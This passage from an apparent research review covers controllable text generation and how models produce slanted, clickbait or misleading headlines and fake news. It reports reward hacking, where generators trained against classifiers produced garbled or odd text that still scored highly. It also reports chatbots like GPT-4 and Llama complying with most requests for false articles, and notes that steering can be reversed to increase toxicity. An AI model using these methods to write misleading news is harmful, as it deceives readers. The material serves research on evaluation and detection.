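PPLM needs access to the model's internals and is slow. In a test reported in *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), it took about 3.1 seconds per token, while the paper's own method, also called GeDi, took 0.095 seconds with the same language model. GeDi runs a small language model twice, once with a control code for the desired attribute and once with the code for its opposite, and compares the two sets of probabilities to score every possible next token at once. An ordinary classifier would have to score each token separately, and a typical vocabulary has more than 20,000.

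The comparison also cancels out what the two codes share. The small model had learned sentiment from film reviews, so both codes made a word like "cinematic" likely and neither gave it an advantage. When Krause and colleagues let the small model write by itself, it tended to turn every prompt into a film review. GeDi can strengthen control by raising the classifier's factor to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, the probability of "soars" in the inflation example would be about 0.90.

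A half-written sentence may not have a recognisable style yet. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) deals with this by training its classifier on the beginnings of texts, each labelled with the attribute of the finished text, so that it learns to predict whether the finished text will have that attribute. When steered towards the topic of space, the system wrote about "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". The word "ship" was not on its list of space words, but it led easily to "Earth", which was. FUDGE needs only the language model's output probabilities, and it considers just the 200 most likely tokens at each step to save time.

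Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the classifier with two more language models, an "expert" trained on text with the attribute and an "anti-expert" trained on text with the opposite one:

p̃(w | t) ∝ p(w | t) × (p⁺(w | t) / p⁻(w | t))^α

If the expert gives "soars" four times the probability that the anti-expert does, steering multiplies the word's weight by 4 when α is 1 and by 16 when α is 2. Liu and colleagues trained their pair on about 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative film reviews. On prompts that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continued positively half the time, steering raised the positive share to 94%, and reversing the sign of α cut it to 4%. Their main application was making models less toxic, where training for three minutes on about 650 toxic comments had a large effect. Reversing the sign there would presumably make a model more toxic with as little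 data and training.

This steering made the text less fluent. The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to another language model. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Steering towards positive sentiment raised perplexity from 29 to 46. The prompt also limited the effect of steering. For prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively without steering, only 36% of the steered continuations were positive.

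None of these formulas is specific to sentiment. A classifier trained on comments labelled by political party, such as those collected from the Facebook pages of members of Congress, would steer a model towards both a party's way of talking and its favourite subjects, since both help to predict the label.

### Fine-tuning and style rewards

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on text in the target style. Liu and Koehn, for example, fine-tune models on sentence pairs made by machine translation. The fine-tuned model writes in the style without a classifier, but it may also have learned other features its examples share.

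Judging a model by style alone can favour one that loses the meaning of the text. Yang and Klein translated informal Spanish conversations into English and wanted the English to be more formal. When they passed the translations through a model fine-tuned on a formality dataset about entertainment and music, average formality, as scored by a classifier, rose from 0.45 to 0.96. But the BLEU score against human-written formal versions fell from 17.0 to 7.9 because much of the meaning was lost. Their method, FUDGE, kept the meaning, with a BLEU score of 18.0, but raised formality only to 0.51.

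Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples. The model writes several versions, a program or a person rates them, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The reward can come from a tone classifier, human preferences or a formula for reading difficulty. If the reward measures only style, training doesn't penalize changes to the content. If the scorer misses certain flaws, the model can learn to produce text that has those flaws and still scores well.

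Dathathri and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 that another team had trained in this way to write positively. A sentiment classifier rated 77.8% of its outputs as positive, but human judges rated only 13.3% as positive. The perplexity was 217, compared with 42 for ordinary GPT-2. The human figure may be somewhat low because the judges saw each output next to one from PPLM. Still, the gap suggests that the training produced text that software classifies as positive but people find odd. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original probabilities.

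### How well current models follow style instructions

Developers train general-purpose models to follow requests such as "make this more formal" or "rewrite this as a tabloid would". However, a model that is able to produce a certain text may not do so when asked.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, distinguished what a model can produce from what people can get it to produce. They showed people something a model had already made and asked them to get the same model to make it again. Their main study used image generators. Other people rated 60% of the attempts as unsatisfactory, and the fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A smaller study of language models had similar results.

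Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured the problem for rewriting. They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. These scores make each text a point in space, and a request is an arrow from one point to another. Suppose a news story has a formality of 0.4 and a difficulty of 0.5, and the user asks to raise the formality to 0.6 without changing the difficulty. The model's version scores 0.7 on both.

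- The steering error is the distance between the result and the target, √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22.
- Miscalibration is the error in the requested direction as a share of the requested change. The model overshot by 0.1 on a change of 0.2, so this is 0.5.
- Side effects are the unrequested movement as a share of all the movement, 0.2 / √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.55.

Chang and colleagues tested models on 2,048 requests to change particular attributes of news articles, social media posts, novels and plot summaries. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored best on side effects, meaning unrequested changes, but its median was still 0.72, so most of the change it made was unrequested. Bigger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, but side effects stayed high in every model family tested. Adding "don't change anything else" to the prompt didn't fix this. Generating many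 versions and keeping the best one worked, but took a lot of computation. In a simpler test with two attributes, reinforcement learning that penalized steering error made a small model perform about as well as picking the best of 128 attempts, though some side effects remained.

The newest models in that study, such as GPT-4.1, are now well behind the best, and the four attributes don't measure whether the facts survived. More recent tests have found different weaknesses. In *HyperStyler* (2026), people judged whether a rewrite meant to imitate a particular author or the untouched source text was closer to that author's style. They chose GPT-5.4's rewrite 47% of the time, so by this measure it did no better than leaving the text alone. A specialised system's rewrites were chosen 61% of the time and preserved the content about as well as GPT-5.4's. Imitating one author from a small sample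 is much harder than adopting a broad tone, which even GPT-3.5 did well. For news, the shifts in certainty that Belem and colleagues found are more worrying than poor imitation of an author.

Users who can run a model on their own machines can also use activation steering. They record the model's activations on text with the style and on text without it, and take the difference between the two averages as a "steering vector" v. While the model writes, they add a multiple of v to its activations h at each step, giving h + αv. A steering vector can be calculated once and reused, whereas PPLM has to calculate a new adjustment for every word. The vector contains every average difference between the two sets of text, so if the sensational examples are mostly about crime, it will probably push the model towards writing about crime as well.

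### Measuring style, content and fluency

Researchers usually judge style transfer on style accuracy, content preservation and fluency, the three criteria listed in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025). Style accuracy is typically the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style. Content preservation is the output's similarity to the source or to a human rewrite, measured by shared words (as in BLEU) or by a model that compares meanings. Researchers measure fluency with perplexity or human ratings.

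Each score is easy to raise at the expense of another. Suppose the task is to make the headline "Inflation edges up to 2.1%" sensational. Typical automatic measures would probably score four possible outputs as follows:

| Output | Style | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inflation edges up to 2.1%" | low | high | high |
| "Fury as star storms off set" | high | low | high |
| "Inflation edges up to 2.1% fury shock chaos" | high | high | low |
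| "Inflation soars to 2.1%" | high | high | high |

Researchers already know the first three tricks. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* notes that a system can inflate its style accuracy by returning random sentences from the target collection. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) describes attaching style words to an unchanged source. It also explains that similarity to the source is a flawed measure of content because it penalises every changed word, including those that had to change to fit the style. Only the last output would mislead a reader, and it passes all three tests.

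Style classifiers also respond to subject matter. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) tested a classifier that names the author of a scientific abstract. It was right for 53.2% of real abstracts, compared with 0.5% expected from guessing. It was still right for 31.0% of abstracts that a model had written from the same outlines in a neutral style. A system could therefore score 31% by writing about the right topic without imitating the author's style.

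Perplexity is biased towards plain modern prose. When Yang and Klein had models complete Shakespeare's couplets, FUDGE's lines had an average perplexity of 71, compared with a worse 334 for Shakespeare's own. Perplexity can also miss obvious faults. In their test of topic control, a fine-tuned model that often just repeated the topic words scored better than the original GPT-2.

Human judges catch many of these failures, but their ratings are hard to compare between studies. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a survey of 97 style-transfer papers which found that descriptions of human evaluation were often incomplete and followed no common standard. Some researchers combine the scores so that one very low score sharply reduces the result. *HyperStyler* uses the geometric mean of style and content, √(s × c). A system that scores 1.0 for style and 0.1 for content gets 0.32, compared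 with 0.55 from an ordinary average. This would penalise the headline about the film star, but "Inflation soars to 2.1%" would still score well.

### Taking the slant out

The same techniques can make a text less slanted. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2020) collected about 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, each showing a sentence before and after an editor made it more neutral. In one pair, the editor changed a game "pilfered from" another to a game "based on" it. In another, the editor changed books "revealing" a world conspiracy to books "alleging" one, which matters more because "revealing" presupposes that the conspiracy exists.

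One of their two systems works in two stages. A detector estimates for each word the probability pᵢ that it is biased. The editing network represents each word as a list of numbers hᵢ, and the system adds a learned vector v in proportion to that probability:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + pᵢv

The vector marks the words to change, and a decoder then writes the new sentence, mostly by copying. In 76% of sentences, the detector's top choice was the word that the Wikipedia editor had changed, compared with 54% for crowd workers. The other system does the whole task in one network, which makes it harder to inspect but makes its output more fluent.

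Pryzant and colleagues also tried both systems on headlines from partisan news sites. Raters scored each edit's bias relative to the original from −2 to 2, with negative scores meaning less bias, and its change in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

| System | Bias | Change in meaning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | −0.51 | 1.17 | −0.46 |
| Single network | −0.39 | 0.75 | −0.14 |

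Both systems reduced bias modestly, but the one that reduced it more also altered the meaning more and made the headlines less fluent. A typical edit changed "Zuckerberg claims" to "Zuckerberg says". BLEU would have been a poor measure of bias, meaning or fluency here. On the Wikipedia test set, copying the biased sentence unchanged scored 91 out of 100, because the editors had altered only one word, and the better of the two systems scored 94.

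The training pairs could also be reversed to train a model to change "based on" to "pilfered from". Neutral wording is not always more accurate, either. Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge that their systems cannot detect when a presupposition is true, so they may weaken a statement that the evidence fully supports. The two-stage system also lets a user choose which word to soften. In one demonstration, selecting "massacre" in a sentence about a man responsible for "the Lapa massacre" changed the phrase to "the Lapa incident".

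## Can these methods write a headline that misrepresents its article?

These methods can write headlines that misrepresent their articles. Headline generators have done so in experiments going back to 2018, usually without being instructed to. There is much less evidence on how well current models do it when instructed to, because most researchers measured something else, such as whether a headline sounds right-wing, attracts readers or shares words with the original.

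### Flipping a headline's political slant

In *Learning to Flip the Bias of News Headlines*, Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) used the cross-aligned autoencoder to try to turn a left-leaning outlet's headline into a right-leaning one, or the reverse.

Their data came from AllSides, a website that groups articles about the same event by the political leaning of the outlet. They collected 6,447 articles, mostly about American politics, and extracted 2,196 pairs of left and right headlines. Each headline takes its outlet's label, so every *New York Times* headline counts as left and every Fox News headline as right. To check these labels, an American news editor independently labelled headlines from four major outlets. The editor called the left-leaning outlets' headlines "left" 3.4 times as often as "right", and the right-leaning outlets' headlines "right" 1.9 times as often as "left".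 This means that about a third of the right-leaning outlets' headlines that the editor labelled either "left" or "right" were labelled "left".

Slant was also harder to isolate than sentiment. In Yelp reviews, "excellent" is 220 times as common in positive text as in negative. Among the political articles, the word most skewed to the right was "Chad", which was 9.5 times as common in right-leaning articles as in left-leaning ones. Words like "tragedy" and "victorious" were equally common on both sides, because both sides praise and condemn but choose different targets. "N.S.A", for the National Security Agency, was about 50 times as common on the left. Punctuation may explain part of that difference, because the *New York Times* writes the abbreviation with full stops and supplied more left-leaning articles than any other outlet.

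A simple classifier could tell left-leaning from right-leaning text with 94% accuracy on whole articles and 76% on single sentences. When Chen and colleagues balanced the most frequent outlets, accuracy on single sentences fell to 59%, against 50% for guessing, so some of the earlier accuracy came from recognising outlets. A headline is about as long as a sentence, so a model can learn little about slant from it.

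About 2,000 headline pairs were too few to train on. The cross-aligned model, a standard summarisation network and the delete-and-replace method of Li and colleagues all failed to produce anything readable from them. Most of the output was repetition, such as "trump he same he for trump". Chen and colleagues therefore added the articles' sentences to the training data, labelling each with its outlet's side. Cross-alignment can use these sentences even though they aren't paired with sentences of the opposite slant. In the test, the model received only a headline, not the article.

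Three journalism editors then compared 200 rewritten headlines, 100 in each direction, with the originals. They found 73 understandable. They judged that 127 were still about the same event and that 83 of those had the opposite slant, a success rate of 41.5%. Since they found only 73 headlines understandable, at least ten of the 83 successes were not understandable to them. A different group of editors had answered the same questions about 100 real pairs from opposing outlets.

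| | Real pairs | Rewritten headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Same event, or mostly | 95% | 63.5% |
| Opposite slant, at least partly | 58% | 52% |
| Both | 57% | 41.5% |
| Agreement on slant (kappa) | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Kappa measures how far judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If judges agree 60% of the time and chance alone would give 44%, kappa is 0.16 / 0.56, or about 0.29. This is weak agreement, so the count of 83 is uncertain. The editors agreed no better about real headlines, which suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from judging slant rather than from the machine's bad grammar.

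In one of the successes, the model rewrote "John McCain urges republicans not to filibuster gun control" as "John McCain has elected to avoid gun control". A filibuster blocks a vote in the US Senate by prolonging the debate, so the original headline meant that McCain was asking colleagues to let the measure proceed. The editors judged the rewrite to describe the same event with the opposite slant. It also changes what McCain did, so it would be a false headline above the original article.

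Chen and colleagues acknowledge that flipping a bias is different from changing a fact, and that nobody could work out McCain's real position from the rewrite. They add that outlets often express a slant by choosing which facts to report. A model given a single headline lacks the facts the other side would have chosen.

ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of summaries, did not usefully distinguish successful flips from failures. It counts the words that an output shares with a reference text, here the real headline from the other side. Successful flips averaged 17 out of 100 and failures 15.

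De Mattei, Cafagna and colleagues (2020), in *CHANGE-IT @ EVALITA 2020*, set a similar task with two Italian newspapers, the left-leaning *la Repubblica* and the right-leaning *Il Giornale*. To restyle a *Repubblica* headline, their own system uses a network trained on *Il Giornale*'s articles and headlines to write a new headline from the *Repubblica* article. Three classifiers then check whether the result looks like an *Il Giornale* headline, matches the original headline and fits the article. On average, 34.5% of the outputs passed all three checks, compared with about three quarters of real headlines.

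The classifier labelled 87% of the outputs as fitting their articles, but the examples show how much a headline can change while staying on topic. A *Repubblica* headline quoted local people in Castelnuovo who were indignant about an attack on "integration that works". The system rewrote this as "Migrants are not refugees anymore", a sweeping claim that the original doesn't make. More than ten teams expressed interest in the task but none submitted a system, so these results describe only the organisers' baseline.

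### Headlines built for appeal

Other researchers wanted headlines that more people would click on. *Deep Headline Generation for Clickbait Detection* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) generated artificial headlines to supply clickbait detectors with labelled examples, which are expensive to collect. Its model encodes the first 100 words of an article and writes a headline from that encoding and a style label, "clickbait" or "not clickbait". Like cross-alignment, it compares whole populations of headlines, but it also uses a discriminator to score whether a headline and an article belong together.

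The researchers tested whether classifiers trained on real headlines could tell the generated clickbait from the generated non-clickbait. For headlines modelled on news sites, the classifiers nearly always could. The researchers did not ask people whether the headlines were attractive. To measure relevance, they converted each headline and article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the two lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

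| Headlines modelled on news sites | Clickbait | Not clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Real headlines | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Shu and colleagues' model | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Both systems reproduced the style far better than the content. For a story headlined "canadian politician calls for terrorism inquiry into pie throwing", the cross-aligned autoencoder generated "this woman s adorable flute and it is actually bad". Shu and colleagues' model generated "here s the results from a pie throw", which mentions the pie but omits the terrorism inquiry. Any reader would notice that headlines this far from their articles don't match them, so they are a poor model of deliberate deception.

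In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to generate Chinese headlines. They first trained a scorer to distinguish between headlines that had attracted many comments and plain ones written by a summarisation model. The scorer agreed with human judges on 65% of a test set, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Its score then became the reward for a headline generator, which soon produced garbled headlines that scored highly. One of them, which translates as "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction", scored 0.99996 out of 1.

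Their solution was to mix the reward with ordinary imitation of human headlines, in proportions that depend on the example:

L = (1 − α) × L_reward + α × L_imitation

Here α is the sensationalism score of the journalist's headline. The model mostly learns to copy a headline that scores 0.9, but with one that scores 0.1 it mostly learns to maximize the reward, because copying dull headlines would teach it to write them.

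Ten people judged each headline for 50 articles. They called 60.8% of the model's headlines sensational, compared with 42.6% for the same network without the reward and 57.8% for the human headlines. The model's lead over the human headlines was not statistically significant, and fluency hardly changed.

For relevance, Xu and colleagues relied on ROUGE, which fell only slightly, from 31.7 to 30.8 on one version of the measure. They took this as a sign that the model could still summarise. But ROUGE is a weak test of whether a headline is faithful. "Headache days fall in drug trial" and "Headache days rise in drug trial" share five of their six words. The paper's own examples include changes that could matter more to a reader than a point of ROUGE:

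| Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|
| "View: the trap of economic recovery in India" | "Will India become the next China?" |
| "The Nikon D600 camera is reported to have black spots when taking photos" | The same report, preceded by "In Serious Trouble!" |
| Chen Guangbiao "admits that he cheated" in an ice-bucket challenge | Chen "responded to 'cheating'" and offered a million yuan to anyone who could do better |

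The Nikon headline mildly exaggerates a real complaint. In each of the other two rows, the headlines give different accounts of the story, and at least one probably misrepresents the article. The misleading headline may not be the sensational one, since the plain headline is false if Chen denied the accusation.

TitleStylist, the system in *Hooks in the Headline* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020), learns to write headlines for about 146,000 summaries of *New York Times* and CNN articles. At the same time, it learns to repair scrambled sentences from a collection in the target style, such as 500,000 clickbait headlines. Both tasks share an encoder, but parts of the decoder are specific to each style, so the system can summarise an article in clickbait style without training on articles paired with clickbait headlines. Three people rated headlines for 50 articles from 1 to 10 on both appeal and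 relevance.

| Headline | Relevance | Attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain machine headline | 6.21 | 8.47 |
| Human headline | 5.89 | 8.93 |
| TitleStylist, humour | 5.87 | 8.93 |
| TitleStylist, romance | 5.86 | 8.87 |
| TitleStylist, clickbait | 5.83 | 9.29 |

The clickbait version was the most attractive and the least relevant, although it was practically as relevant as the human headlines. Jin and colleagues treat this as evidence that the headlines are not too exaggerated. However, the raters judged how closely a headline's meaning was related to the story, and a closely related headline can still be wrong. One article described Turkey's fear that a war in Iraq would let Iraqi Kurds form their own state. In the humour style, TitleStylist produced "What if there is a war with Kurds?", which names the wrong opponent. The clickbait version, "For Turkey, a long, hard road", makes no claim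 specific enough to be false.

*StyleBART* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) improved on these results by training small add-on modules for each style, which a user can switch without retraining the headline writer. Raters gave its clickbait headlines 6.76 for relevance and 6.96 for attraction, compared with 6.00 and 6.16 for TitleStylist. TitleStylist had scored 9.29 for attraction in the 2020 study, so such ratings mean little outside their own study.

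One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a misleading headline that scores well on style. The article explains that growth in Cyber Monday sales is flattening because retailers now spread their online offers over the whole Thanksgiving holiday. StyleBART's clickbait headline is "Is cyber monday the end of online shopping?" According to the article, the shopping day is fading, but online shopping is not. Because the headline is a question, it asserts nothing false, but it suggests a possibility that the article gives no reason to consider. Wang and colleagues present the headline as a success because it raises the reader's curiosity.

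### Mistakes in ordinary headline writing

Systems that aim only to write a good headline also misrepresent articles. In *Importance-Aware Learning for Neural Headline Editing* (2019), an expert examined 100 headlines from a system that suggests replacements for a writer's own headline. The expert considered nearly 53% of them inappropriate for the article. Of those, 76%, or about 40 headlines, had errors of comprehension or logic. Nicknames caused many of these errors. For instance, Chinese basketball fans call Carmelo Anthony "Melon", and the system had no source for that information.

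A wrong guess can also look plausible. *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (2020) describes a report that suspected Muslim militants had killed five men who had formed a village patrol. The opening sentence didn't name the place, which was in southern Egypt. A standard model wrote "Suspected Militants Kill Five in Kashmir", perhaps because similar attacks in its training data often happened there. A second model, trained on filtered and artificial headlines, left out the location and wrote "Suspected Muslim Militants Kill Five". The standard model also added "dollar lower against yen" to a headline about rising Tokyo shares. The two often occur together, but the source text didn't confirm that they had that day.

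Experts who evaluated a Finnish system's headlines for *Automatic Generation of Factual News Headlines in Finnish* (2022) found them usually close to usable, but the paper concludes that the system was far from ready to run without an editor. Most of its language errors were repetition, which is easier to spot than a wrong location.

More recent evidence comes from GATTINA, an Italian headline-writing task in a large set of language-model tests. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025) gave articles from the science news services ANSA Scienza and Galileo to four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two professional journalists read a small sample of the headlines and found several that were misleading, although nobody had asked the models to mislead.

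| Journalists' headline | Model's headline | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Biotechnology, double-digit growth confirmed in Italy" | "The future is already here, but Italy risks being left behind" | Takes the opposite view to the article |
| "Pandemic, superspreading events have a key role" | "The hidden map of the pandemic: true cause of coronavirus spread discovered" | Invents a map and a "true cause" |
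| "Difficult Moon, heart-stopping arrival for the Slim lander" | "The Japanese Moon landing: a half success" | Gives a verdict that doesn't match the article |

The biotechnology headline came from the largest of the four models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. It is the clearest failure, because someone who read only the headline would believe the opposite of what the article reported. The pandemic headline is closer to traditional clickbait, and the journalists called such headlines dishonest.

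They also noticed that the models tended to use definitive wording, which left less room for ambiguity than the editors' headlines did. That fits the shifts in certainty that Belem and colleagues found when models rewrote scientific findings as news. In one case, though, the largest model kept the "could" in a headline about a gene-editing technique that could raise the risk of tumours, and the journalists preferred its version to the original.

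Nissim and colleagues don't report how many headlines the journalists read or what share were wrong, so the examples show that the errors occur but not how often. An automatic classifier that scored how well each headline matched its article gave the largest model 0.686 and a model about a ninth of its size 0.683. Either the two models were equally faithful or the classifier couldn't detect the difference. All four models are far weaker than the best ones in late 2026, which may make fewer such mistakes.

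### Invented headlines from small models

McCutcheon and Brogly (2025), in *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?*, tested deliberate deception more directly by asking 14 models to invent fake news headlines. The models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card. Each received 2,000 requests, half for absurd or low-quality headlines and half for believable ones, for a total of 28,000 responses. The headlines described events ranging from an alien invasion that crashes the stock market to the discovery of a new species of giant squid off Cape Town.

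The models refused 19 times, or in 0.07% of cases. Ten refusals came from one version of Llama, and only four of the 19 were in response to requests for a believable headline. This is good evidence that safety training does little to stop small models from complying with such requests. However, the low rate may partly reflect the task, since the instructions described the headlines as fictional and many of the results, like the one about the squid, would harm nobody. The count may also be too low, because McCutcheon and Brogly detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and would have missed any worded differently.

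Their test of realism is much weaker. They reused two classifiers from an earlier project, trained to sort mostly human-written headlines into low and high quality based on experts' ratings of the websites that published them. A classifier was correct if it rated the absurd headlines low and the believable ones high. Excluding two Gemma models with repetitive output, the better classifier was right for 54% to 64% of headlines, depending on the model that wrote them, and the other for 35% to 49%. McCutcheon and Brogly infer that the headlines did not closely resemble human-written ones.

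The inference doesn't follow, because the classifiers had learned to predict a website's reputation, not whether a headline is believable or whether a person wrote it. The better classifier put 74% of all the headlines in the low group, including 62% of those meant to be believable. The models may have failed to imitate professional journalism, or the classifier may have worked badly on unfamiliar text. Its accuracy was highest, at 89%, on one of the Gemma models that kept repeating themselves, so high accuracy didn't indicate realism either. The study didn't use human readers, who would have been a better test.

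The study also does not show whether these models can misrepresent an article, because they had no articles to work from. A headline about an imaginary squid is false, but it has no story to distort. Misrepresenting a real story is a different task, because the headline must also stay close enough to the text to seem legitimate, as the omission headline about the headache drug does.

To test this directly, researchers would give a model real articles, ask for headlines that mislead in a specified way, and have people who know the articles judge what each headline implies. They would also need faithful headlines from the same model for comparison, and a count of refusals. None of the experiments above did all of this. Chen and colleagues came close by deliberately changing slant, but their model did not receive the article in the test, and most of its output was hard to understand.

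There is therefore little direct evidence about the strongest current models. The closest is Belem and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but these come from rewriting single sentences and concern only certainty. Such models can very likely write a misleading headline, since leaving out a caveat is easier than most of the writing they already do. It is harder to guess how often they would refuse, especially when the user asks for a "punchier" headline and never mentions deception.

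## Can whole articles be rewritten to mislead, and does it happen?

Language models can write or rewrite whole articles to mislead, and people have used them to do it. In 2019 researchers showed that a model could produce a convincing false article from little more than a headline. Since then, journalists, academics and AI companies have documented propaganda operations that use such models. AI systems also distort news by accident, which can mislead readers too but has different causes.

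### Grover: an article from a headline

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built a system called Grover to study machine-written fake news before it became common. Grover treats a news article as five fields and models their joint probability:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

The domain is the outlet's web address, which largely determines the style. During training, the researchers randomly split each article's fields into two groups, and the model learned to predict the second group from the first. As a result, it can fill in any missing field from the ones a user supplies. One demonstration has three steps:

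1. The user supplies an outlet, a date and an anti-vaccine headline, and Grover writes the body.
2. Grover invents an author to go with it.
3. Grover replaces the user's headline with one that suits the new body better.

The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 outlets. Training took two weeks and cost about $25,000 in computing, which many propagandists could have afforded even then.

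Zellers and colleagues tested whether Grover, a language model, could rewrite articles from known propaganda sites. They gave Grover the details of each article, such as its outlet and headline, and had it write a new body and then a new headline. Three crowd workers rated each article on whether it read as if it came from a trustworthy source. The human-written propaganda averaged 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's versions averaged 2.42. For ordinary news, the human originals were rated higher than Grover's versions.

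The paper calls this rewriting, but Grover never received the original body, so the test was of controlled text generation, not restyling. The new article was usually consistent with the old headline (2.64 out of 3, compared with 2.85 for the human versions), but nothing kept it consistent with the original's other claims. The researchers acknowledge that the trust question mostly measures style. Grover made propaganda sound more professional, which doesn't establish that readers would believe more of it.

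They then trained several detectors on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people. The table shows the share of other articles that each detector correctly labelled as human or machine. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Smallest Grover | Middle Grover | Largest Grover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Grover, retrained as a detector | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |
| Middle Grover, retrained as a detector | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
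| GPT-2, middle size | 88.0% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| BERT, a language model that reads in both directions | 93.7% | 78.9% | 68.0% |
| FastText, a simple classifier of words and phrases | 70.0% | 65.4% | 63.8% |

Grover was the best detector of its own writing, and Zellers and colleagues used this to argue for releasing such models publicly. Part of the explanation is how Grover picks words. At each step, it kept only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 96%, but people sometimes use words from the other 4%. If human writing followed the model's probabilities exactly, the chance that a text of n tokens would contain no such word is 0.96ⁿ, or about one in 700 million for 500 tokens. The absence of these words is therefore a strong sign that a machine wrote the text, but only a detector with word probabilities similar to the generator's can easily notice it. Removing the cut-off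 doesn't help a forger avoid detection, because each odd word makes more odd words likely and the text drifts away from normal English.

The 92% accuracy also depended on having thousands of examples from the same generator. With 16 to 256 examples, accuracy stayed near 50%, though adding articles from a weaker version of Grover raised it to about 78%. A platform facing a new propaganda site would be in roughly this position, because it would have few examples of the site's output. Grover is also tiny by current standards, so these figures don't show how well anyone can detect text from today's models.

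### Translating between misleading and credible styles

Saldanha, Garimella and Volkova (2020) came closer to true style transfer in *Understanding and Explicitly Measuring Linguistic and Stylistic Properties of Deception*, though they used tweets rather than whole articles. They collected 319,000 tweets from 231 accounts that experts had classed as deceptive, such as those of propaganda and hoax sites, and about a million from 340 credible news accounts.

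Unlike cross-alignment, the method Saldanha and colleagues used needs pairs of deceptive and credible tweets, which they found automatically. They paired two tweets if both appeared on the same day and had the same subject, verb and object. The credible tweet also had to include every person, place and organisation named in the deceptive one, and at least 70% of the deceptive tweet's nouns. After removing pairs whose wording was too similar or too different, they had 105,365 left. They used these to train networks to turn deceptive tweets into credible ones and credible tweets into deceptive ones.

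Making deceptive tweets sound credible was harder than making credible tweets sound deceptive. This is somewhat reassuring, since a propagandist would want to do the first. With the topic held constant, deceptive tweets were shorter, less readable, more biased and more subjective than credible ones.

The labels limit what the networks could learn. They apply to accounts, not individual tweets, so a true tweet from a propaganda site counts as deceptive. And because the two tweets in a pair make roughly the same statement, the networks learned how different outlets phrase a story but had little opportunity to learn how a false story differs from a true one.

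In a second experiment in the same paper, Saldanha and colleagues trained a model to write tweets from scratch, given only a category. For the credible category it produced "punjab police arrest two suspects suspected of carrying explosives", although it had no information about an arrest, so a credible style is little guarantee of accuracy. A classifier trained on real tweets sorted the generated ones by category almost as well as real ones, scoring 0.67 on generated tweets and 0.73 on real ones on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and wrong labels. But a classifier trained on generated tweets scored 0.81 on generated tweets and only 0.29 on real ones, so the generated tweets evidently had quirks of their own.

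In *Style-News*, Wang, Chang and Peng (2024) returned to whole articles and tried to imitate particular publishers. Their generator, based on GPT-2, learns from examples that each contain a publisher's name, a headline or summary, and the article. Training also involves two classifiers, one that predicts which publisher the article imitates and one that predicts whether a person or a machine wrote it. The generator and classifiers are meant to improve together.

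On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, an automatic check recognised the intended publisher in 96% of the new system's articles, compared with 84% for Grover's method. Plain GPT-2 reached 93%, so these two publishers may be easy to tell apart. Content was harder to preserve, and the new system's articles scored only 18 out of 100 for word overlap with the real ones, though this was well above GPT-2's 8. Like the usual measures of style transfer, the paper's measures of generated articles don't check whether the claims are true.

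### Will chatbots write false articles on request?

Grover and Style-News required users to run a specialised model. Today the main obstacle is that a general-purpose chatbot may refuse the request. Early chatbots usually complied. Soon after GPT-4's release, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked it to reproduce 100 false narratives. NewsGuard's *Trotz Versprechungen von OpenAI* reports that GPT-4 produced all 100, whereas GPT-3.5 had produced 80.

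The most detailed recent test is Khan, Dogan and colleagues' *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026). They collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false and turned them into 440 requests, such as one for an article about women being banned from driving in a certain city. They put every request to GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 in eight languages, and native speakers checked whether each model had written the article or refused because the claim was false.

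Llama and GPT-4o usually wrote the requested article. Llama complied least often, 68% of the time, for claims about the United States in English. In Nepali, it complied at least 97% of the time for every region. For claims about Cameroon, GPT-4o complied 77% of the time in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu.

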